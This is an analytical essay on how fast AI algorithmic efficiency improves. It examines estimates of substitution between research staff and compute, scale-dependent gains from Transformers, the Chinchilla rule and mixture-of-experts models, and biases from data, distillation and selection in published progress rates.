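log(compute per worker) = constant + σ × log(wage / price of compute)

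If compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, companies should use more of it per worker, and σ measures how much more. The regression includes a separate constant for each company, so it mainly compares each company with itself over time.

Whitfill and Wu's data on the companies vary in quality. Staff numbers come from the business database PitchBook and include all employees, not only researchers. They calculated average wages from the published accounts of DeepMind up to 2023 and of OpenAI for 2016 to 2018, and filled the gaps with salary websites, job advertisements and news reports. For the price of compute, they used the rental price per operation of the chips each company was probably using.

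Research compute was the weakest variable, because no yearly figures exist. Whitfill and Wu took estimates of the compute each company used to train its models and assumed that research compute was always a third of that, the ratio of research to training spending reported for OpenAI in 2024. By Epoch AI's grouping of the same spending reports, everything other than the final training runs cost about nine times as much as those runs, so a third may be far too low. The constant in the regression would absorb a fixed error in the ratio, but σ would be biased if the true ratio changed over time.

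This regression gave σ = 2.58, which makes people and compute strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then considered a different research function. As the largest models grow, researchers may need to test their ideas on larger models too. The useful input is then the number of experiments a company can run at close to frontier size, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its training runs. Many researchers save compute by extrapolating from smaller experiments, but as long as the proportion saved stays the same, this multiplies the number of experiments by a constant and has no effect on σ. Using the number of near-frontier experiments as the input adds training compute to the regression, and the estimate of σ drops to −0.10.

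The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At σ = 0, people and experiments are perfect complements, so a laboratory that hires more researchers without running more frontier-size experiments gets no extra research.

The same facts can support both answers. Suppose that over several years wages stay flat, the price of an operation halves, and the largest training runs grow eightfold. Meanwhile, a laboratory doubles its staff and uses eight times as much research compute, so its wage bill doubles and its spending on compute quadruples.

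If compute is measured in operations, its price relative to wages has halved and the laboratory has responded by using four times as much per worker, so σ = ln 4 / ln 2 = 2. If compute is measured in frontier-size experiments, its price relative to wages has quadrupled, because each experiment now needs eight times as many operations at half the price. The laboratory runs the same number of experiments as before with twice the staff, so experiments per worker have halved and σ = ln 2 / ln 4 = 0.5.

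In both calculations the laboratory spends a growing share of its budget on compute. This means that the laboratory is replacing people with chips if compute has become cheaper, or that it can't easily do without experiments if they have become more expensive. Whitfill and Wu explain their two results the same way.

They repeated both regressions with parts of the data left out or measured differently.

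| Version | σ, counting compute | σ, counting frontier-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The last version uses the general level of skilled wages near each company, in case some other change raised both researchers' pay and their use of compute. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, which is fair for the second column of estimates. In the first column, however, adjusting the compute prices moves σ from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1, which would make people and compute complements. The estimate from 2020 onwards has a standard error of about 0.65, so it is also compatible with values below 1. The finding that people and compute are substitutes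 therefore depends a good deal on how one measures the price of compute.

The near-zero estimates look more stable but have a serious weakness. Because Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a fixed fraction of training compute, the number of frontier-size experiments in their data never changes. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The fixed fraction also puts training compute on both sides of the regression. Once it cancels out, only the number of staff is left to explain, so σ near zero means that staff numbers hardly responded to relative prices at a given level of training compute. Companies that were hiring as fast as they could would produce the same pattern, whatever their research function. The regression explains 98% of the variation in the data, but a close fit is expected when the same variable is on both sides.

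If compute alone were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the regression shouldn't change σ, but it changes σ completely. This is a good reason to doubt the first version and favours the second, though both could be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Whitfill and Wu wanted σ in order to find out when AI systems that replace human researchers could make progress accelerate explosively on fixed hardware. In the notation used here, their conditions are:

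- r > 1 if σ is above 1;
- r × (1−s) > 1 if σ equals 1;
- β < 0 if σ is below 1.

If β were negative, ideas would get easier to find as efficiency rises, and even a constant human workforce could produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. So their model almost rules out an explosion when the inputs are complements, however productive past research has been.

### Objections to the ceiling

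Tom Davidson, co-author of the Forethought report on automated AI research, doubts in a 2025 essay that a CES ceiling is a reliable guide to what automated researchers could do. Whitfill and Wu cite the essay as a summary of this debate.

One of his objections is that estimates of σ before Whitfill and Wu came from other parts of the economy, such as manufacturing plants, where the inputs are workers and machines. It is unclear whether they apply to researchers and experiments. These estimates also describe modest changes in the mix of inputs, while the ceiling applies when labour grows a thousandfold or more. This objection weakens any specific figure for the ceiling, including 32, but it doesn't show that there is no bottleneck, since the true ceiling could just as well be lower.

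Davidson also argues that automated researchers could be faster and more capable than people, as well as more numerous. They might choose experiments better, design smaller ones that answer the same question, or stop failing runs earlier. The CES function treats all labour as identical, which Whitfill and Wu list as a limitation of their study. If better researchers learn more from each operation, the effect is the same as having more compute, and the ceiling rises. It is unknown how much compute they could save, because companies already have strong reasons to avoid wasting experiments.

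A further objection is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles on a fixed stock of chips. The company can now run twice as many AI researchers, and if each experiment also needs half as much compute, it can run twice as many experiments. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever the value of σ, so the fixed stock of chips doesn't cap research effort. The condition for explosive growth is then r > 1 even if researchers and compute are complements. This requires efficiency to improve both for running AI researchers and for running experiments. If new methods reduced the compute needed to run AI models but not to train them, experiments would still hold research back.

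This is not possible in Whitfill and Wu's second version, where every experiment has to keep pace with the frontier. A better algorithm then improves the experiments and the frontier model in the same proportion, so the number of frontier-size experiments stays the same. A company could stop enlarging its biggest model and spend the savings on more experiments, but that would work only if experiments at the old size still showed which ideas would improve larger models.

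## Algorithms whose value grows with the size of the training run

A scale-dependent algorithm saves a larger share of compute on larger training runs, so its measured benefit keeps rising as companies enlarge their runs, even if nobody discovers anything new. Estimates of the return to research, however, treat algorithmic efficiency as one number that rises when researchers discover something.

### The compute-equivalent gain as a function

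Finding a name in an alphabetical list by repeatedly halving it is about 50 times as fast as reading from the top if the list has a thousand names, and about 25,000 times as fast if it has a million. Reading from the top twice as quickly halves the time for a list of any length.

The compute-equivalent gain measures how much compute a new training algorithm saves over an old one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT define it as a function of compute, f(C). If a model needs C operations to reach some level of performance with the old algorithm, it needs only C / f(C) with the new one. The new algorithm is scale-invariant if f(C) is constant and scale-dependent if f(C) changes with C.

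Loss curves show how such a gain can grow. A language model's loss falls towards a floor that no model can beat, because text is never fully predictable. The part above the floor usually follows a power law in training compute:

old algorithm: loss above floor = a × C^(−α_old)

new algorithm: loss above floor = b × C^(−α_new)

The exponents α_old and α_new determine how steeply the loss falls. To find the gain, give the new algorithm C / f(C) operations, set the two losses equal and solve for f:

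f(C) = (a/b)^(1/α_new) × C^(1 − α_old/α_new)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is a constant that depends only on a and b. If the new algorithm has the larger exponent, the gain grows as a power of C without limit. With α_old = 0.06 and α_new = 0.08, for example, it grows as C^0.25, so a fivefold gain at 10^16 FLOP becomes 50-fold at 10^20 and 500-fold at 10^24. By the same algebra, a new algorithm can be worse than the old one on small runs and better on large ones.

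In this formula, C is the old algorithm's compute. If C is instead the new algorithm's compute, the gain grows faster, as C^(α_new/α_old − 1). In the example the exponent is one third, because a 1,000-fold increase in the new algorithm's compute matches a 10,000-fold increase in the old one's.

Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if training runs are large enough to use them. One function with this property is capability = T × min(A, T), where T is the size of the training run and A is the quality of the algorithms. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. If capability were instead equal to effective compute (A × T), the second improvement would multiply it by ten.

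### Many small improvements

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues had inferred from published models. They began with ablation experiments, in which they trained small Transformers, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

Most components made little difference. The choice among three common schedules for changing the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) made a difference of less than 5%. Newer activation functions, which shape the output of each artificial neuron, and newer ways of encoding word order brought small gains. The larger gains came from normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range, and from the optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters. Normalising before each block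 of the network instead of after it gave a gain of 1.87. The AdamW optimiser gave a gain of 1.67 over the older stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

The gains also overlapped. Two changes that both make training more stable, for instance, may partly duplicate each other's effect. Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from switching to the Transformer from its predecessor, predicts a total gain of a factor of 21.7. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the complete modern model with the old one, the gain was only a factor of 7.9. Combining separately published improvements can therefore badly overstate their total value.

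Three other improvements are hard to test on small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates of their gains from earlier research: at most 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, 1.68-fold for better tokenisers (which split text into tokens) and at most 3-fold for better training data. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9-fold gain gives about 80-fold. Even with these generous estimates, a gain of more than 250-fold remains unexplained.

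### LSTMs and Transformers

The missing gain could come from algorithms that help more on larger training runs. The obvious candidate was the Transformer, which replaced the long short-term memory network (LSTM) in language modelling from 2017 onward. An LSTM processes text in order and carries forward a running summary, whereas a Transformer can directly access any earlier token in its context.

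Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million on web text. They also trained a "Retro Transformer" with older choices of activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. For each design, they found the lowest loss at each amount of compute, subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the results from 10^16 FLOP upwards.

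The curves for the modern and Retro Transformers were almost parallel, so the later refinements saved roughly the same proportion of compute at every size tested. The curves for Transformers trained with AdamW and with SGD were also almost parallel. The LSTM's curve was flatter. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it. Extending the fitted curves to the size of training runs in 2017 gives a ratio of about 77.

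That last figure is an extrapolation, but two earlier estimates are similar. Ho and colleagues attributed a 60-fold gain to the Transformer, and Sanderson and colleagues estimated a 20- to 50-fold gain for runs of around 10^19 FLOP. A comparison at a single training-run size could not have shown that the gain was still growing with scale.

### Kaplan and Chinchilla

The other major change whose value depends on scale was a new rule for dividing extra training compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of it for larger models. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow about equally, a rule now named after their model Chinchilla. Later work traced Kaplan's result to the small size of the experiments and some details of method, such as leaving the parameters that represent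 individual tokens out of the count of model size.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain instead of measuring it. They assumed that the loss formula from the Chinchilla study is correct, computed the loss of a model that follows Kaplan's rule, and asked how little compute the Chinchilla rule would need to reach the same loss. The gain is:

M(C) = 1.85 × 10^(−20) × C × (28,738 / C^0.2482 + 20.34 / C^0.0756)^6.512

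For a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model of 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. On the assumed formula, the best choice is about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. Evaluating M(C) at several budgets gives:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.6 |
| 10^18 | 1.1 |
| 10^19 | 1.0 |
| 10^20 | 1.2 |
| 10^22 | 3.4 |
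| 10^24 | 18 |

The two rules agree at around 10^19 FLOP, so a developer training at that size would have noticed no benefit from switching. The gain shrinks as training runs approach that size and grows beyond it. However, not all developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, and Gundlach and colleagues don't claim to know how much the correction actually helped.

### Adding up the gains

To compare these results with the historical record, Gundlach and colleagues took a typical run size for each year from the trend among notable models, whose training compute grew about 4.1-fold a year and was 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in 2023. Training compute for each year's best model grew even faster.

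At the 2023 size, the total gain over an LSTM is 3,360. The change from LSTMs to Transformers that follow Kaplan's rule contributes a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla rule 3.7. Everything else contributes about 2.6, most of it the assumed factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models. Because the factors multiply, their shares have to be calculated from logarithms:

(ln 352 + ln 3.7) / ln 3,360 = 7.17 / 8.12 = 88%

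Two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues can reconstruct. Their total excludes data and tokenisers because the estimates are uncertain. Including both at their full values of 3 and 1.68 would raise the total to about 17,000, not far from 22,000, and the two scale-dependent changes would still account for 74% of it.

The first version of the study, from November 2025, gave a total of 21,400, with 91% from the same two changes. That total is higher largely because it ran to 2025. For 2023, the first version gave 6,930, about twice the current figure. This remaining difference comes entirely from the comparison with LSTMs, where the factor fell from 725 to 352. The Chinchilla factor of 3.7 and the factor of 2.6 for everything else did not change.

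The revised LSTM runs are the likely cause. In the first version, the LSTMs had at most 11.2 million parameters, and the gains at the two loss levels were 6.3 and 26, compared with 7.9 and 29 in the current version. The gain therefore grew 4.1-fold between the two levels in the first version and 3.7-fold in the current one. This modest difference in slope became a factor of two when the curves were extended to runs tens of thousands of times larger.

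### One invention that looks like many

Suppose researchers invent one scale-dependent algorithm and then stop, while companies keep using it on larger training runs. Each year, an analyst compares the compute used to train the best model with the compute the previous algorithm would have needed to match that model. The measured gain rises every year only because the runs get larger, but the analyst reports steady algorithmic progress.

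Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of modern Transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design and differ only in training compute. The series' gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but its gain over a dense Transformer (one without experts) stays at twofold because they assume that experts give that gain at every size. Since compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the gain over the LSTM rises roughly as the cube root of compute. The table starts that gain at an arbitrary 100.

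| Year | Training compute | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 163 | 2 |
| 2 | 17 | 266 | 2 |
| 3 | 69 | 433 | 2 |

Both columns are correct, but the LSTM column measures how much a company saves by not using a technology from before 2017, which no longer matters to the company. An analyst who extrapolated that column to predict next year's improvement over this year's model would expect a 63% gain and get none. The problem gets worse as the old algorithm becomes more outdated, because the gap between it and current practice can widen indefinitely even while current practice doesn't improve.

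Estimates that fit an average trend don't use a single reference algorithm, but they can still count the effect of a steeper loss curve as progress over time, because later models were also larger. The main method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, for example, assumes that progress never changes the slope.

Holding the size of the run fixed gives a very different rate. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* does this with figures from the first version of the MIT study. With runs growing as they did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every seven months. With runs fixed at 10^18 FLOP, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. (The text of the first version mentions a gain of only 20 at 10^18 FLOP, but that is hard to square with its own measured gain of 26 on smaller runs.)

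The 13-month figure averages over one big jump. Most of the 155-fold gain came from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, which a developer can do only once. The remaining gains were small for a developer who already had a Transformer and could not enlarge it.

Developers with larger budgets therefore gained more from new algorithms. Over the same years, a university group training at 10^18 FLOP gained far less than a company training at 10^24 FLOP. An efficiency growth rate measured on the largest models applies only to companies whose hardware was growing.

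### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest Transformer in the MIT experiments used roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP, counting six operations per parameter per token. The typical notable run in 2023 used about 60,000 times as much. The claims about 2023 all depend on two fitted lines staying straight over that range.

The gain is very sensitive to the scaling exponents. Gundlach and colleagues report a Transformer exponent of 0.094 in their first version. If the LSTM's exponent is 0.070, which roughly reproduces the 63% annual improvement, the gain grows 44-fold over a 60,000-fold increase in compute. If the LSTM's exponent were 10% higher, the gain would grow only 11-fold, and if it were 10% lower, the gain would grow over 200-fold.

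The 88% share is more robust, so the result is better evidence of which changes mattered than of how much they added. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the exponents by up to 25%, the two scale-dependent changes still supplied most of the gain. This is unsurprising because the scale-invariant changes contribute a factor of only 2.6, and even a much smaller gain from the Transformer would exceed that.

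Small runs can also mislead if the curves bend. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits loss curves with a steep part at small scale and a flatter part at large scale. The exponents differed somewhat between optimisers in the steep part, but were all 0.029 or 0.030 in the flatter part. This supports treating optimisers as scale-invariant. It also shows that a difference in slope on small models can disappear on larger ones, and nobody has ruled this out for the difference between LSTMs and Transformers.

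The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They used settings from a 2017 study of models with about 10 million parameters, tuned the learning rate at several sizes and extrapolated to the others. Turning off dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training, made a large difference, cutting a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. They acknowledge that a thorough search for better settings at every size might narrow the gap or even change the slope.

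Poor tuning could explain the difference in slope between LSTMs and Transformers. It misled researchers about SGD, which they long considered inferior for training Transformers, until a 2025 study found that it performs almost as well with the right settings. However, Gundlach and colleagues found that an LSTM with one layer did better than one with two at both the smallest and largest sizes, so they didn't simply choose a weak design. Droppo and Elibol also found a steeper curve for Transformers in speech modelling in 2021. That independent result makes it less likely that tuning alone explains the difference, although it is weak evidence of the exact size of the difference for text.

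All of this concerns pretraining loss. Forethought argues that gains from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers probably also grow with scale. A weak model almost never succeeds at a hard task, so there are few successes to reinforce, and small models trained this way level off earlier. But nobody has measured a compute-equivalent gain for reinforcement learning across sizes. Some improvements may instead help less at larger scale. Forethought cites a study in which removing low-quality training data helped at low compute but lost its value as compute grew.

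### Mixture-of-experts models

Drawing on earlier studies, Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture-of-experts models as a constant twofold gain. In these models, many small networks called experts replace part of each layer, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can then have many parameters but use only a fraction of them for each token.

More recent experiments suggest that the gain is larger and grows with compute. For *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters at the Chinese company Ant Group. They varied the share of experts that each token uses from 100% down to 0.8%, and adjusted model size, data, batch size and learning rate to the compute budget. Between 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP, using a smaller share of the experts always reduced the loss, and the advantage over a dense model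 grew with the budget.

"Towards Greater Leverage" gives a formula for the efficiency gain of mixture-of-experts models, meaning how many times more compute a dense model would need to perform equally well. The gain depends on the share of active experts, the size of each expert and the training compute. For a model that activates 3.1% of its experts and whose experts are close to the best size, the formula gives a gain of about 2.9 at 10^18 FLOP, 4.6 at 10^20 and 7.2 at 10^22. Each tenfold increase in compute raises the gain by about 26%.

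To test the formula, Tian and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. They trained both on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with less than a seventh of the compute. The mixture-of-experts model used more than ten times as much compute as the largest of the earlier test runs, so the formula held at a larger scale than the data it was based on. But the test compared only one pair of models, and the company was choosing a design for its own product line.

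If the formula holds, the series of models that made no progress against a dense Transformer would improve by about 15% a year, because compute grows 4.1-fold a year and each tenfold increase adds 26%. That is still far below the 63% against an LSTM. It would also make inventions appear to arrive slightly faster, although the mixture-of-experts design is again the same every year.

The size of the effect is unsettled. Forethought reports that *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* estimates a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP, more than four times the value from Tian and colleagues' formula. Part of the difference may come from how researchers set up the comparison. Tian and colleagues found that a mixture-of-experts model should use fewer operations per token than the best dense model for the same compute budget, and should train on more data. Comparing the two using the best settings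 for a dense model would therefore understate the gain.

These results add little to the 3,360-fold total for 2023 because the most effective recipes came later, so they matter more for progress since then. Gundlach and colleagues mention that newer ways of scaling the number of experts might be scale-dependent.

### Whether new designs can change the exponent

A gain that grows 26% with each tenfold increase in compute requires a scaling exponent only about 10% larger than the dense model's. Over a few orders of magnitude of compute, such a gain is hard to distinguish from a constant one. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a constant gain. Its theory yields the same exponents as for dense networks when model size is measured by active parameters, and the overhead of routing tokens to experts changes only the multiplying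 constants.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, claim more broadly that all current language models share the same exponents. They attribute these to general features of Transformers, such as how a network packs many concepts into a limited width and averages over its layers. If they are right, changes to data and architecture improve only the coefficients, so their compute-equivalent gains would stay constant as training runs grow.

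This can be consistent with the LSTM result. Liu and Gore's argument is about today's models, and they accept that another design might have better exponents. The move from LSTMs to Transformers could have been such a change, and later changes could have altered only the coefficients. The nearly parallel curves of the modern and Retro Transformers fit this explanation, but the results of Tian and colleagues don't.

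*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) directly challenges Liu and Gore's claim. It reports several changes to the Transformer that make the loss fall more steeply as compute increases. The largest effect came from making the network deeper during training, either by adding layers or by passing the data through the same layers more times. One such model, with 7.4 billion parameters, matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks with about a twentieth of the compute, and its advantage grew with scale. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so the twentyfold figure probably includes other improvements made since then. To test Liu and Gore's claim, the model has to be compared with an otherwise identical modern Transformer, over a range of compute wide enough to tell a steeper curve from a lower one.

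## Other explanations of the measured gains

Analysts estimate algorithmic progress by subtracting the effect of growing training compute from the measured gains. Cunningham and colleagues compare these estimates to total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that labour and capital don't explain. An analyst who underestimates the effect of compute will count the difference as algorithmic progress, even if nobody discovered anything.

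### How the compute term changes the answer

On broad measures of capability, models improve roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of their training compute. If k is the slope of that line and growth rates are logarithmic, then:

growth of algorithmic efficiency = (yearly gain in capability / k) − growth of training compute

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines scores on 38 benchmarks into one scale, on which the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. Its main method takes the slope k from three families of Llama models, which Meta trained at several sizes with one recipe per family. The slopes differ considerably between families, and a single line through all models with known compute is steeper still. The table applies the formula to four of these slopes, assuming that training compute grew 4.5-fold a year and research effort threefold.

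| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly growth of efficiency | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 22-fold | 2.8 |
| Average of three Llama families | 0.168 | 5.9-fold | 1.6 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All models together | 0.22 | 2.7-fold | 0.9 |

The published rates for the same slopes are 20, 6, 4 and 2.7. Every row covers the same models improving at the same speed, but r, the return to research, ranges from 0.9 to 2.8 depending on how much of the improvement the analyst credits to compute.

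Errors in estimates of compute growth also affect the measured gains. Developers rarely disclose how much compute they use for post-training or for generating synthetic data. If total training compute grew sixfold a year instead of 4.5-fold, the average slope would give 4.4-fold growth in efficiency instead of 5.9-fold.

### Large models came later

Training runs grew while algorithms improved, so a regression on all models at once can separate the effects of scale and algorithms only if some models are larger or smaller than usual for their date. Those models may also have better or worse algorithms than usual.

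Suppose two laboratories release models in the same month, one trained with 10^23 FLOP and the other with 10^24. If their algorithms are equally efficient and the true slope is 0.168, the larger model should be 0.39 units better. If the small laboratory's algorithms are three times as efficient, which may be the only reason anyone noticed its model, the gap shrinks to 0.20 units. An analyst who assumes equal algorithms then estimates a slope of 0.088, and the formula above gives more than 100-fold yearly progress instead of 5.9-fold. If the large laboratory has the threefold advantage instead, the estimated slope is 0.248 and the estimated yearly progress is only twofold.

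The 2024 regression by Ho and colleagues assumed that all laboratories had equally good algorithms at any given date. Parker Whitfill criticised this assumption in a 2025 note on selection bias. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, summarising the criticism, writes that the bias could make the published growth rate too high or too low, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes the possible correction as about an order of magnitude in estimated progress.

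These similar-sounding descriptions can have very different consequences. If growth is nine times slower, a threefold yearly gain becomes a gain of 13% a year, and r falls from 1 to 0.11. If the total gain between 2012 and 2023 was 2,200-fold rather than 22,000-fold, efficiency still about doubled each year, and r is about 0.64. Ho calls the criticism potentially devastating for the 2024 estimate, of which he was the lead author.

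Comparing models within the same family avoids most of this problem, because their algorithms are nearly identical. However, each Llama family contributes only four models, and the researchers could not explain why Llama 3.1 has such a low slope.

### Better data

A model can also improve because its developers chose better text to train on. The standard definition counts this as algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, objects that the name misleads forecasters about where the gains came from. Early language models learned from barely filtered web pages. Developers now filter heavily, adjust the mix of sources and add synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. Ho notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including the practice environments used in reinforcement learning.

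Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared the gains from changes to the model and changes to the data. For the model, they replaced the GPT-2 recipe with that of OLMo-2, a recent open model with a newer optimiser, normalisation, activation functions and position encodings. For the data, they replaced OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, with modern collections such as UltraFineWeb. The makers of these collections search the whole web and may train a classifier to predict which pages will improve a model. Better data accounted for most of the gain, but Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the work on models between 2019 and 2024 mattered much less.

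This result is compatible with the importance of the Transformer. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so a comparison that starts with it leaves out the largest architectural gain. Gundlach and colleagues, who started from the older LSTM networks, also found that later changes to the Transformer added little. Architecture can therefore account for most of the gains since 2012 while data accounts for most of those since 2019.

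The size of the data gain is less certain. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large 2024 comparison of training datasets. Its creators claim a tenfold efficiency gain for their best dataset, DCLM-Baseline. Most of the older web datasets there were within a factor of three of one another, at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. A tenfold gain from data between 2019 and 2024 would be 1.6-fold a year, or about 40% of a threefold yearly rate on a logarithmic scale. Loss is also an imperfect way to compare datasets, because a model scores better on text that resembles its training data.

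Better data affects r in two ways. Finding a better filter is research, and the usual count of staff and compute already includes it. Buying more expert-written examples is closer to buying another input, which the usual count leaves out. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of research spending goes to data purchases, but suppose it is a fifth, and that these purchases grow tenfold a year while all other research spending grows threefold. Research effort then grows 3.8-fold instead of threefold, so if efficiency grows threefold, r is 0.82 instead of 1.

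Better data may also explain some progress that larger training runs cannot. Ho observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was a more likely reason than scale-dependent algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pretraining text gives a one-time boost, but that companies can probably keep producing more data for post-training.

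Millidge concedes that algorithms in the narrow sense have begun to contribute more. His examples include DeepSeek's more efficient form of attention and Muon, an optimiser that has started to replace AdamW. Reinforcement learning is a mixed case, because it began to work partly as a result of better data. That data had produced models that sometimes solved hard problems on their own, which gave the training something to reward.

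Developers can also choose data that raises benchmark scores without improving a model much in other ways. "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" checked for this by comparing benchmarks that leading companies report results on with benchmarks they don't. Models came out 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. Benchmark targeting is therefore unlikely to explain most of the measured gain, although companies may optimise for skills that both groups of benchmarks test.

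### Catching up and moving ahead

Many estimates measure how quickly the compute needed for an old capability falls. A developer catching up has help that the first developer lacked, such as distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of BERT, a 2018 language model, and took 3% as much compute to train.

DistilBERT took about 3% of BERT's compute, which would usually be counted as a 33-fold gain in efficiency. But DistilBERT could not have been made without BERT, and the two together took 103% of BERT's compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce a known capability, but not the compute needed to reach it the first time. A company at the frontier has no stronger model to distill from, except perhaps an unreleased one of its own.

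Estimates of catch-up progress are high. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from AI, estimated it by comparing models that reached the same capability at different dates. According to Ho's survey, Scher's median result in 2025 was 16-fold a year, and his overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

"A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" made a similar calculation for ten overlapping ranges of capability. For each range, the researchers took the first model to reach it and looked for later models that did so with less compute. The required compute fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. In the two highest ranges it fell by a factor of only 2, but each estimate is based on at most a dozen models.

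The study's main estimate, sixfold a year, is based on the most capable models instead and excludes those known to be distilled. Including them lowers the rate only to about fivefold, so known distillation does not explain why the frontier estimate is high. Some distillation may be undisclosed, though. The researchers think OpenAI may have partly distilled its o3 model from GPT-4.5, and companies rarely say how much synthetic data they use.

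Similar estimates of progress can measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three estimates that the compute required halves every six to eight months. Two concern the compute needed to train a model, while the third concerns the compute needed to run one, and the essay attributes most of that third gain to distillation. Combining the three would not make an estimate of frontier training progress more reliable.

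### Do larger budgets gain more?

If algorithms favour large runs, a year of progress should add more capability at large training budgets than at small ones. "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" describes a test of this prediction, but the researchers did not carry it out because they had too few frontier models trained with widely different amounts of compute.

They did publish the kind of data the test would need. For each of 19 levels of compute between about 10^23 and 10^26.7 FLOP, they collected models trained with a similar amount of compute (within a factor of 1.4), kept those that set a new record at that level, and fitted a trend.

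| Training compute (FLOP) | Levels | Capability gained per year | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 to 10^24 | 7 | 0.1 to 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 10^24 to 10^25 | 7 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Above 10^25 | 5 | 0.2 to 1.2 | 0.4 |

The rate of gain shows no clear trend with size. Gains are fastest at the smallest level and also fast at the two levels above 10^26 FLOP, but those two have only three models each. Neighbouring levels share some models, so there are fewer than 19 independent results.

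Even strong scale dependence would be hard to see in these figures. Suppose all progress steepens the line relating capability to log compute, with a gain of zero at 10^16 FLOP and 0.3 units a year at 10^24. The yearly gain would then be 0.26 units at 10^23 FLOP and 0.38 at 10^26. The difference of 0.12 is much smaller than the scatter among neighbouring levels, so the data neither support nor contradict the idea that algorithmic progress helps large runs more.

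### How far the estimates can move

Ho's 2026 survey gives reasons to revise the published rates up or down. The intervals for pretraining estimates already range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Whitfill's criticism could drastically lower the 2024 estimate, and benchmark gains may somewhat overstate gains in real use.

On the other hand, every estimate misses at least part of the progress in post-training. The survey cites a calculation that early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Earlier work found that a single post-training technique often improved performance as much as using five to 30 times the training compute, though the gains from different techniques may overlap.

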